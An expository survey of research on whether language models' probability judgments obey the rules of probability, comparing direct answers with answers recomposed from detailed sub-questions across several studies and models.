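# When a language model's detailed answers contradict its overall answer, which one it believes

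## Detailed questions, overall questions and how a model's probability is read

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one piece at a time. When asked, it can also give the probability that a shipment will arrive late or that a claim in a news report is true. Such a probability looks like a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Psychologists have known for decades that people's credences often break the rules of probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four language models the kind of linked questions that psychologists had asked people, and the models' answers broke the rules in a similar pattern.

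A questioner can ask a model for the probability of a whole claim in a single question, which gives the aggregate, or direct, answer. Alternatively, the questioner can split the claim into parts, cases or sub-questions and ask about each. Combining these fine-grained answers using the rules of probability gives the recomposed answer. The direct and recomposed answers often differ, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either as a measure of what the model believes.

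The choice matters in practice because a tester must establish what a model believed to decide whether it lied. Some designs for safer AI also depend on the two answers agreeing. The research organisation LawZero is developing a system, Scientist AI, that can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. Potash (2026) points out in *Latent Coherence* that if the two answers disagree, the system's answer depends on how someone happened to divide the question.

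### The rules that link the answers

Write P(A) for the probability of a claim A, and P(X | z) for the probability of X on the supposition that z is true. Most of the research relies on four rules:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A model that gives 0.8 to "the bridge will close" is committed to 0.2 for "the bridge will not close".
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every situation in which both claims hold is a situation in which A holds, so adding a claim can never raise the probability.
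- P(z₁) + P(z₂) + … = 1, where the z's form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.
- P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), with the sum running over a partition. This is the law of total probability.

The law of total probability holds because exactly one of the z's is true. If X happens, it happens together with exactly one z, so P(X) is the sum of the terms P(X and z). Each term equals P(z) times P(X | z). The sum is therefore a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so a recomposed answer cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest.

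A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability function could have produced all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose money. A model's answers can be tested for coherence only if the questions concern the same events and share the same background information. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) therefore opens every test question with the same paragraph, which defines three labels and states that exactly one applies. Without such a statement, a model could coherently give three faults probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, leaving 0.1 for an unlisted fault.

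### The machine part

Suppose a model reads an inspection log showing that a machine part has exactly one of three faults. We ask the model how likely the part is to fail within a month, and it answers 0.70. We also ask separately how likely each fault is, and how likely the part is to fail if it has that fault. The two middle columns below show the model's answers.

| Fault | P(fault) | P(failure given fault) | Product |
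|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Cracked housing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Blocked inlet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.46 |

The recomposed answer is 0.46, which is 24 percentage points below the direct answer. Potash, who built test items of nearly this form about faulty pumps, measures the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is about 0.85 for 0.70 and about −0.16 for 0.46. The residual, the direct answer's log-odds minus the recomposed answer's, is therefore about 1.01. This means the odds of failure are about 2.7 times as high under the direct answer as under the recomposed one.

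Log-odds are less familiar than percentage points, but they better reflect the importance of changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, and log-odds count it about as heavily as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so Potash first raises any answer below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers any answer above 0.99 to 0.99.

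### Four ways to take a probability from a model

The figure of 0.70 has to come from somewhere, and researchers obtain such figures in several ways. The way they choose is the readout.

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. A first-token readout uses these probabilities directly. Li and colleagues told the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer yes or no and took the 100 most likely next tokens. They added up the probabilities of the variants of "yes" and, separately, of "no", then divided the "yes" total by the sum of the two. If the totals were 0.63 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no", the readout would be 0.63 / 0.90, or 0.70. The method needs access to token probabilities, and Terranova, Birch and Ross note in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) that companies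 often withhold these for their leading models. It also works poorly for models that reason in writing before they answer. For these models, according to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the first token's probability does not measure the probability of the model's eventual answer.

Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the words before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced them.

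A simpler method is to ask the model to state its probability as a number. This works with any model that returns text, and it lets the model reason first. But stated numbers can be coarse. When Li and colleagues collected 960 of them from Qwen3.8-27B, the model gave only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

A tester can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) drew 16 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took each group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. If 11 of the 16 replies are that the part will fail, the readout is 0.69. Matta and colleagues state an assumption that most users of the method leave unstated, which is that the spread of a model's replies equals its uncertainty about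 the world. The two can differ, because a model with a credence of 0.7 in failure that always gives the likelier answer would reply "it will fail" all 16 times, and the readout would be 1.

The fourth readout uses a probe instead of the model's output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a forecasting model to predict whether its forecasts would be correct. The probes' probabilities matched the actual success rate much better than the model's stated confidence did. What a probe measures depends on what researchers trained it to predict. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one probe for how often a model is right and another for the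 confidence it states. Both worked to some degree, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activations.

The readouts are therefore not interchangeable. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best guide to how often a model was right and stated numbers the worst. In Li and colleagues' tests, the two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B erred in opposite directions. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up, on average, to less than 1 under the first-token readout and to more than 1 when the model stated them. A fair comparison has to use the same readout for the direct answer and the fine-grained answers, because mixing them could produce a residual that comes only from the difference between readouts.

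### One conversation or several

The machine-part example takes seven questions: one about failure, one about each of the three faults, and one about failure given each fault. Potash sends every question in a separate call, so the model never sees its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also start with separate sessions, reasoning that in ordinary use different questions come from different users with no shared context.

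When all the questions are asked in a single conversation, the model can calculate the overall answer, 0.46, by multiplying and adding the six fine-grained answers already in the context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares this arrangement with separate conversations. According to the paper, separate conversations test whether one probability distribution could represent the model's responses across independent interactions, while a single conversation tests only the weaker claim that the model stays consistent within one context. Violations of the rules fell sharply in the single conversation for all three models tested. But Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent it ten linked questions in one request.

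Asking the questions in separate conversations stops the model from adjusting its answers to fit one another, so agreement among them is better evidence of a settled opinion than agreement within one conversation. But a person who contradicts a remark they made last week, and corrects the inconsistency when reminded, may well have a considered view that only the reminder brings out. Agreement within one conversation could come from such a view or from arithmetic on numbers already in the text.

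### What coherence does not guarantee

Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of assigning a fair coin probabilities of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which are coherent but both wrong. Andrews and Sarkar offer a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecast has no contradictions for a bet to exploit. True frequencies obey the rules of probability, however, so answers that match them perfectly must be coherent, and an incoherent set must contain at least one inaccurate answer.

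A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes over many cases, so that 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a whole population of answers, so a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reported probability does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such a model can also be incoherent. For example, suppose it gives 0.7 to each of ten claims, seven of which are true, and two of the ten are "the part will fail" and "the part will not fail". The model is calibrated on the set, but its probabilities for failure and no failure add up to 1.4.

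Even together, coherence and calibration would not show that a model's probabilities carry any information about a particular case. Li and colleagues describe a useless system that assigns 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to the denial of each, whatever the evidence. It satisfies every rule in their tests, and it is calibrated because exactly one of the three labels is correct.

A model's answers can be repeatable and still incoherent. A model could return the same seven figures about the machine part every time it was asked, and the residual would always be 1.01. Andrews and Sarkar saw something close to this in the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Over five passes, 95% of its answers were identical, and averaging the passes removed only a modest part of the incoherence.

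Unsteady answers can also make a model look incoherent even when its opinions fit together on average. Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice and used the differences to estimate that unsteadiness alone would make the probabilities of a statement and its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.013 on average. The actual miss was 0.064. Potash asks some questions in three wordings and treats each residual as the sum of a fixed part due to the question and a random part due to the wording. If three wordings of the machine-part questions gave residuals of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, nearly all of the gap would be fixed. Residuals of 1.0, −0.8 and −0.2 would average to zero and point to unstable answers. An average of three still contains some random variation, so Potash squares each question's average residual, takes the mean over all questions, and subtracts a third of the variance due to wording.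 The square root of the result measures persistent incoherence, the disagreement that remains after rewording and averaging.

### Which answer is wrong

If the residual of 1.01 is persistent, at least one of the seven answers about the machine part has to change, but the rules don't identify which. Lowering the direct answer to 0.46 restores coherence. So does keeping the direct answer at 0.70 and raising the three conditional probabilities from 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. A third repair keeps the direct answer and all three conditional probabilities but sets the probability of a worn bearing to 1, since the probability of failure under that fault is exactly 0.70. This last repair suggests that the model may have based its overall answer only on the most likely fault. The same numbers are equally compatible with the overall answer being sound and the detailed answers being poor.

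The size of the residual limits how accurate the two answers can be. Whatever the true probability is, the log-odds errors of the direct answer and the recomposed answer must add up to at least 1.01, so at least one answer is off by half that or more. To learn which one, a tester needs a source of truth outside the model. Potash included a computed correct probability for each test item, and which answer was less accurate varied from model to model. Where the two answers were more than 0.5 log-odds apart, the recomposed answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

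Matta and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses, that a model's underlying credences are coherent and that the readout reports them accurately. If the reported probabilities break a rule of probability, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the violation alone doesn't show which. The model's credences may contradict each other, or they may be consistent and the method of asking may have distorted them.

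## What tests of negations, conjunctions and partitions found

The simplest tests of coherence need only a few answers. A tester can check whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, whether two claims together are rated no more probable than one of them alone, or whether the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives add up to 1. None of these tests needs a conditional probability, so an error is easier to interpret than a residual from the seven questions about the machine part.

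### Combinations that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other half were about political and social developments, such as cities banning fossil-fuel vehicles and a third of new cars being electric. Each model gave probabilities for the single events and for combinations such as "A and B", "B and not A" and "A or B".

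The researchers then added and subtracted these answers in eight ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. Two of the eight are:

- Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Z₃ is easier to check. Rainy days and cold days without rain make up all the days that are rainy or cold, so the first two terms must add up to the third. In Z₁, the first two terms each count the days that are both rainy and cold, and the last two terms each subtract them.

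All four models deviated from zero in a pattern that psychologists had already seen in people. The average was near zero when an expression had as many positive terms as negative ones, as Z₁ does. It was larger with one extra positive term, as in Z₃, and larger again with two. Raising every answer by a similar amount would produce this pattern. If a model's answers were all 0.05 too high, the errors would cancel in Z₁ but leave 0.05 in Z₃ and 0.10 in an expression with two extra positive terms. Zhu and Griffiths attribute the excess to a pull towards the middle of the scale.

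The cancellation also means that a good result on Z₁ is weak evidence of coherence. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would score zero on Z₁ and 0.5 on Z₃. In both model families, the larger model deviated less and its answers varied less when the researchers repeated a question, but no model was fully coherent. All four models are now several generations old, so the study is a better guide to the kind of error to look for than to how often current models make it.

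### Ten linked questions about one text

In September 2026, Li and colleagues ran a more detailed test on two current models. The company TypeSafe built the first, Jev, for automated decisions. The second, Qwen3.8-27B, had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

The test used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether a premise implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 gave a medical research question and passages from a study without its conclusion, and the label was the study's answer (yes, no or inconclusive). The researchers asked three questions about each label: whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth question was multiple choice and covered all three labels.

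The table shows the main results, with X, Y and Z standing for the three labels. The Qwen figures come from first-token probabilities.

| Quantity (average) | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of P(X) + P(not X) from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(not X) | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Distance of P(Y or Z) from P(Y) + P(Z) | 0 | 0.138 | 0.158 |
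| Distance of P(not X) from P(Y or Z) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Distance of yes/no answer from multiple-choice answer | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The two models erred in opposite directions. Jev's three separate probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts, while Qwen's usually added up to less than 1. Across 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, Qwen gave both less than 0.5 in 196 pairs, so software that rejected any statement below 0.5 would reject both. Jev gave both less than 0.5 in one pair and both more than 0.5 in 31. Qwen did worst on the label "entailment", which means that the premise implies the hypothesis. On average, Qwen gave 0.11 to the statement that this label applied and only 0.42 to the statement that it didn't.

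When Qwen stated its probabilities as numbers, its average error on negations fell to 0.122. It had errors above 0.1 on 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but those errors were much larger than Jev's.

Much of Jev's incoherence comes from giving single labels too much probability. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. The sum for a statement and its negation includes this excess once, and the sum over all three labels includes it three times, which accounts for the total of 1.14. People also tend to give three or more alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 1, as support theory in psychology predicts.

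Li and colleagues tried to repair Jev's three answers by dividing each by their total, but the distance from the multiple-choice answers rose from 0.091 to 0.096. Jev's answers to the separate questions therefore differ from its multiple-choice answers in the relative likelihood of the labels as well as in the total.

Several features of the test could have exaggerated the difference between the models. A model that answers close to 0 or 1 has little room to miss the total, so a more confident model can look more coherent. The researchers therefore selected 253 pairs in which both models gave the statement a similar probability, and found errors of 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" are hard to read and could also have affected the results, but without the two labels that created them, Jev's error was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385. Averaging Jev's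 two passes through the questions barely changed its error, so random variation explained little of it.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. Each kind of question had only one wording, and Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060. That is almost as large as its error on negations, so some of that error may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Such sensitivity would not explain most of Qwen's error on negations, which was 0.293, because its answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.106.

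Jev's error also depended more on its confidence than Qwen's did. Jev's error was 0.142 when its probability for the statement was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's error was 0.296 in the first group and 0.272 in the second. The models largely agreed about which labels were likely (rank correlation 0.87), but the sizes of their errors were only weakly correlated (0.18). If difficult texts were the main cause of incoherence, the two models should have failed on more of the same texts.

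### Less confidence in an easier question

Matta and colleagues tested the rule that a model's confidence on a two-step question should not fall when it is told the answer to the first step. For example, if a model is asked who is married to the director of a certain film, telling it who the director is should make the question easier, because only the second step remains. With confidence measured by repeated sampling, a reasoning model from the Qwen family was less confident on the easier question in 31% of cases.

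The model's stated confidence broke the same rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was close to 1 for almost everything, and two answers of 1.0 satisfy the rule whatever the questions are. Stated confidence did badly on a different test, which used 1,500 factual questions. The researchers collected the different answers the model gave to each question over 16 replies and added up its stated confidence in them. Only one answer can be correct, so the total should be at most 1. It differed from 1 by about 5 on average, which means the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

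Results for five other models on the two-step test ranged from 14% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 40% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The standard errors were between 7 and 9 percentage points, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

Not all of these cases are incoherent. Suppose a model is sure that the film's director is Smith, and sure whom Smith married, but the director is actually Jones. The model will be confident in its answer to the full question. If it is then told that the director is Jones, it may have no idea whom Jones married, so its confidence will fall. The two answers don't contradict each other, because they concern different people's marriages. The 31% therefore includes both violations of probability theory and confident mistakes about the first step.

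The researchers also compared the model's confidence in the whole answer with the product of its confidence in the two steps. In the Qwen model the average gap was 0.257 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling. A confident mistake about the first step can create a gap here too, because the test uses the model's confidence in the correct first answer.

Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their own comparisons are more mixed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training on human preferences had a calibration error of 0.325, down from 0.365, but its gap on two-step questions was 15% larger. Asking the smaller Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its gap from 0.244 to 0.144. Its sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed, with the average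 difference between rewordings of a question falling from 0.498 to 0.488.

### GPT-5 and the word "probably"

The strongest evidence of coherence comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The study repeated an experiment in which Americans had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states. GPT-5 answered the questions 553 times, each time as one of the original participants, with that person's age, gender, education and home state. Each run had 78 questions and instructions to give quick, intuitive estimates.

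The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. The sum of its probabilities for the four possible combinations of winners in two states differed from 1 by about 0.001, compared with 1.25 for the human participants.

These figures probably overstate how well separate answers from GPT-5 would fit together. At each question, the model could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio, it could still see any earlier answer about Trump's chance there and subtract that number from 100. The questions also named both outcomes, "Trump wins" and "Biden wins", which a model may handle better than a statement that contains "not".

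GPT-5 did less well on combinations of events. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events happening together, it gave the pair a higher probability than at least one of the events alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People made this error in 58.5% of their judgments, and in more than a third of those cases they rated the pair above both events. GPT-5 almost never rated the pair above both. It answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the 18.8% includes differences of a single point. It made the corresponding error with "or", rating "A or B" less likely than at least one of the two events, in 18.7% of judgments.

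To check whether GPT-5 was relying on its knowledge of the 2020 results, the researchers asked 100 of the simulated participants the same questions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. The error rate for pairs fell to 12.9%, so knowledge of the outcome does not explain GPT-5's advantage over people.

They also found a correlation of 0.97 between the rates of the two errors across simulated participants, compared with 0.03 for people. They interpret this as a sign that the two errors share a mechanism. But half of the simulated participants answered about Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the other half about Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The choice of states strongly affected both error rates, which could produce part of the correlation.

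In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) dispute that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. They tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether that person might be there.

The main score is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always answers yes scores 0. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The best was Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

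This evidence against the GPT-5 result is weaker than it looks, because Hasan and colleagues did not test GPT-5. The closest model in their set, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.455. They also turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it, whereas GPT-5 used its default level of reasoning in the election study.

The negated questions lowered the scores. Average accuracy was only 29% on questions that began "Does it not follow that", which an English speaker can take as an invitation to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 18% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The best models look much stronger without the negated questions. Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones, while Opus 4.7 accepted 89% and rejected 87%. Most models still did badly on the remaining questions,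 and only 10 of the 29 scored above 0.5.

Some of the questions tested whether models would infer that "A and B" is probable from "A is probable" and "B is probable". This inference is invalid, because two independent events can each have a probability of 0.6 while the probability that both happen is 0.36. Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the premises were about two people attending one event, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the same change lowered the rate from 100% to 4%. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected the inference at least 99% of the time in both versions.

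The reverse inference is valid, since two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. When GPT-5.4-mini was told that two people would probably both be at a party, it agreed in 23% of cases that the first would probably be there, and in 66% that the second would. If the model answered by comparing probabilities, it should not matter which of the two people it was asked about.

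### New versions of the Linda problem

The best-known test of conjunctions comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. People tended to choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The problem and its solution appear in so many texts that a language model can give the right answer without applying that reasoning.

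In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original problem and an edited version with the same structure. In both, one option was that a person had a certain occupation, and the other was that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and incorrectly in all 500 responses to the edited version, where it gave the correct option a probability of only 2% to 3%.

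To see how general the failure was, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It got nine scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time. Responses to the same scenario were so similar that the evidence is closer to 30 observations than to 15,000, and the 54% could change considerably with another set of scenarios.

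The order of the options also mattered. Accuracy was 40% when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second, and in two scenarios changing the order raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev's perfect score on the original Linda problem was a poor guide to its performance on new versions, though Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it memorised the original.

Jev does not reason in writing. A model that does might recognise the rule in an unfamiliar setting, but there is less evidence on this. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the Linda problem so that the famous solution no longer applied. The new description stated that Linda was active in the feminist movement. The options were that she was a bank teller or that she was active in the movement, so the second was certain. The paper presents the solution from OpenAI's reasoning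 model o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium", its term for one form of interference from the familiar puzzle.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) covered a wider range of counterintuitive probability problems. Models generally did better with explicit reasoning, although some correct answers may have depended on recognising familiar wording.

Recent general-purpose models make few errors on ordinary conjunction questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no such errors on its English items for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and error rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Sonnet 4.6 also made no errors in eight of nine other languages, and erred on 5% of items in Japanese. But all five models did badly on a less familiar test, which checked whether their probabilities moved in the expected direction as the strength of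 some factor increased. The probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English cases.

GPT-5's answers about the election are therefore the best large-scale evidence of how a reasoning model handles conjunctions. The election questions did not resemble the Linda problem, yet GPT-5 still broke the conjunction rule in between an eighth and a fifth of its judgments, mostly by small amounts. It is not yet known how a current reasoning model would do on the 30 scenarios that Imperatrice and colleagues wrote for Jev.

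### What the models share and where they differ

Across these studies, success on one rule poorly predicted success on another. Jev came within 0.064 of the correct total for a statement and its negation, but missed the total for three labels by more than twice as much. GPT-5 was almost perfect on pairs of opposite outcomes but made errors on conjunctions. Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on one set of conjunction questions and many on another that used the word "probably". Testing only negations, or only well-known puzzles, would make some of these models seem much more coherent than they are.

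In most of the studies that tried it, changing a question without changing its logic also affected the answers, though some models were much more sensitive than others. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected the false inference about conjunctions under both wordings, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 almost completely reversed its answer from one wording to the other.

Larger models are not reliably more coherent. They were more coherent in both families that Zhu and Griffiths tested, but Hasan and colleagues found that the tendency to favour yes or no weakened unevenly with size in three of four model families and grew in the fourth.

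Whether the probabilities add up to more or less than 1 also depends on the model, which affects any overall answer built from detailed ones. In the machine-part example, the probabilities of the three faults added up to 1 and the recomposed probability of failure was 0.46. If they had instead added up to 1.14, Jev's average for three labels, with each fault's share of the total unchanged, the same conditional probabilities would have given 0.52. With Qwen's average total of 0.71, they would have given 0.33. The direct answer of 0.70 is higher than all three figures, but the size of the gap would depend partly on the error in the total, which is unrelated to how likely each fault is to cause a failure.

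## What happens when a question is split into cases or steps

Some questions split into parts that a model has to combine by reasoning. To judge whether a factory will close, for example, a reader may first need to judge whether the newspaper that denied the closure is reliable. Potash built test items around such questions and compared models' direct answers with answers recomposed from the parts.

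### Inferring a hidden fact

Each item contains a short set of invented records and a question about an event X, such as a pump failing within 30 days. The probability of X depends on another fact, z, which the model usually has to infer from the records. There are four families of items:

- In source items, one to three sources have reported on a claim, and the records show how often each source was right in the past. The fact z is whether one of the sources is careful or careless.
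- In diagnostic items, the records are an inspection log, and z is which of three faults a machine has.
- In causal items, the records are a table of counts. The model has to predict what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, such as charging a battery slowly, and z is a background factor, such as which production line made the battery.
- HoVer items come from an existing collection of claims that take several facts to verify. Gemini 3.8 Flash split each claim into sub-claims and replaced the real names with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory. The fact z is either whether a linking sub-claim is true or whether a source is careful.

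One source item asks whether a textile plant will close. The evidence includes a report in the fictional Vigoum Gazette that it will not. Given all the records, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model estimates these probabilities in separate calls.

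Items in every family except the causal one come in two versions. The full version states every probability the calculation needs, while the qualitative version uses words such as "usually". The correct answer to a qualitative item depends on the unstated numbers those words stand for, so an apparent error may partly reflect how a model translates "usually" into a number. This does not affect the residual, which compares the model's answers only with each other.

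Potash gave the same 1,590 prompts to seven models. The main comparison covers 90 items from the source, diagnostic and HoVer families. The table's results are in log-odds. The mean residual is the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction, and wording noise is how much the gap typically varies between wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Wording noise | Persistent incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
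| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Opus and 6.1 for Haiku. The estimates of persistent incoherence are less certain because they are based on 83 tests. Their 95% intervals exclude zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

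GLM and Gemini had the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's residuals varied just as much, but around nonzero values. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. Those few raise its persistent incoherence above its mean residual, because the persistent incoherence measure squares each gap before averaging.

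Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its recomposed answers, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 lower. Adjusting each model's answers by a fixed amount would not remove most of the persistent incoherence, because most of it came from gaps that differed from item to item.

The gaps were largest on qualitative HoVer items, where several uncertain sub-claims and sources bear on one answer. The mean residual on these items was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models had little trouble with simple calculations. On source and diagnostic items that stated every probability, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055, although there were only five shared items of each kind. Six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on the qualitative diagnostic items, so verbal evidence alone did not cause large gaps.

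Simpler tests would have missed most of this. For example, when the models gave probabilities for all possible values of z, the median difference between the sum and 1 was at most 0.02 for every model.

### Which answer was closer to the truth

In every model, tests with larger residuals tended to have less accurate direct answers. The rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Some correlation is unavoidable, since a large residual means that at least one answer is wrong. Even when a model's two answers differed by at most 0.1, its direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average.

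Each model was given 130 tests, and the next table shows which answer was less accurate when the two were more than 0.5 apart. Each HoVer item supplies two tests, one for each choice of z. The errors are average distances from the correct probability, in log-odds.

| Model | Tests | Error of direct answer | Error of recomposed answer | Recomposed answer closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 100% |
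| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Someone who trusted the detailed answers over the overall answer would have done better with Gemini and worse with Haiku and DeepSeek. All three models answered the same questions, split in the same way, so the difference must come from the models. Neither always trusting the detailed answers nor always trusting the overall answer would therefore be best for all three.

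But the counts are small. Gemini's 64% is 16 tests out of 25, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Haiku's 9 out of 32 is stronger evidence, since a coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Both calculations overstate the evidence somewhat, because two tests from the same HoVer item share a direct answer. Over all 130 tests, Gemini's recomposed answer was closer to the truth in 49%, and the other models' in 39% to 47%. Recomposing lowered the average error only for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and by no more than 0.07.

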